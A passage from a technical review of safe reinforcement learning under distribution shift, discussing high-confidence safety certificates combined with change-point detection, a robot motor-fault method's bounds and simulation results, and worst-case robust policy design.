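No published method appears to combine a Seldonian or other high-confidence safety test with a change-point test in full Markov decision processes and prove a bound for the whole cycle. Nguyen and Huynh come closest. They consider a robot with a weakened motor. The robot's current task is unaffected because it hardly uses that motor, but the robot has to prepare for a future task that may depend on it.

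1. The robot makes a few test movements. Their results update the probability that each motor is faulty.
2. If a result is more likely with a fault than without one, it also updates the estimate of how much strength the motor has left.
3. Further test movements refine this estimate.
4. The method corrects the policy by changing the commands to the motor. If the motor has exactly half its strength left, the command doubles.
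5. For each possible task, the method predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the return, and computes the lower bound μ − σ·√((1 − α)/α).
6. If the lower bound reaches a required minimum, the robot uses the corrected policy. Otherwise, it uses a fallback.

With α = 0.05, the bound is 4.4 standard deviations below the mean. It holds for a distribution of any shape if the predicted mean and standard deviation are right. The guarantee therefore depends on a calibrated model of the fault, and it also assumes that at most one motor changes. The formal propositions show that errors in estimating a fault's severity don't affect the search for its location, and that reusing the first test results can't make decisions worse on average if the model is calibrated. Unlike the bound derived above, the propositions don't cover repeated shifts or certificates.

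In simulations, the method had the lowest certificate violation rate of eight methods, but the rate was still 15%. It was 27% in a test with fault severities missing from the calibration data, although the method chose the fallback in 64% of cases in that test. If α was 0.05, violations this frequent mean that the predictions were not calibrated. Detection rates ranged from 16.5% for a humanoid robot to 99.5% for a swimming one. A detection rate of 16.5% would mean a β of over 0.8 in the sum above, so the bound would provide almost no protection.

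Other methods have some of the necessary parts:

| Source | Detects unannounced jumps | Safety check | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | no | high-confidence comparison with the safe policy | full MDPs |
| Mukherjee | yes | limit on total reward | bandits |
| Gerogiannis and colleagues | yes | none | full MDPs |
| Li and colleagues | yes | none | full MDPs |
| Nguyen and Huynh | yes, one change | lower bound on return, if the model is calibrated | full MDPs |

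*Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) proves high-probability bounds on the quality of policies learned from recorded data and on their regret when deployed. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm that uses change-point detection to group regimes and learns a policy for each, but it has to keep learning during deployment. Neither a regret bound nor a separate policy for each regime ensures that the deployed policy is at least as good as a trusted one.

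The missing combination doesn't seem to require new mathematics, since the bound above uses only standard tools. The difficulty is meeting the bound's assumptions with realistic amounts of data.

### Designing for the worst case

An operator could avoid having to detect shifts by choosing one policy that performs acceptably in every regime that might occur. In the running example, B has the highest worst-case success rate, at 50% in both regimes. Choosing x less often than B does lowers the success rate after the shift, and choosing it more often lowers the rate before the shift. Running B throughout involves no detection delay or false alarms and requires no further certificates.

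Worst-case design gives up 0.3 successes per episode for as long as A would have worked. Eight good episodes of A make up for the 2.4 successes lost before the alarm, so detection earns more total reward if A is already certified and shifts are rare. Worst-case design is better if 12 bad episodes are unacceptable, or if regimes end before the learner can certify anything.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) offers some evidence on this trade-off from simulated industrial control. It compares model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the process, with a robust version that allows for errors in the model. The robust version reduced the rate of unsafe deployments from 18.7% to 11.2%, but coverage, roughly the share of cases in which the system may run, fell from 93.2% to 71.4%. This suggests that robust planning can greatly reduce coverage and still leave many unsafe deployments. The comparison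 doesn't include a system that detects shifts and re-certifies, so it can't show whether that approach is better than robust planning.

The result also depends heavily on which regimes the operator thinks of. Suppose the operator adds the shift from an earlier section in which B's success rate falls to 20%. A succeeds in 30% of episodes after either shift, so it now has the better worst case. Adding this one shift changes the choice from B to A and lowers the best guaranteed success rate from 50% to 30%.
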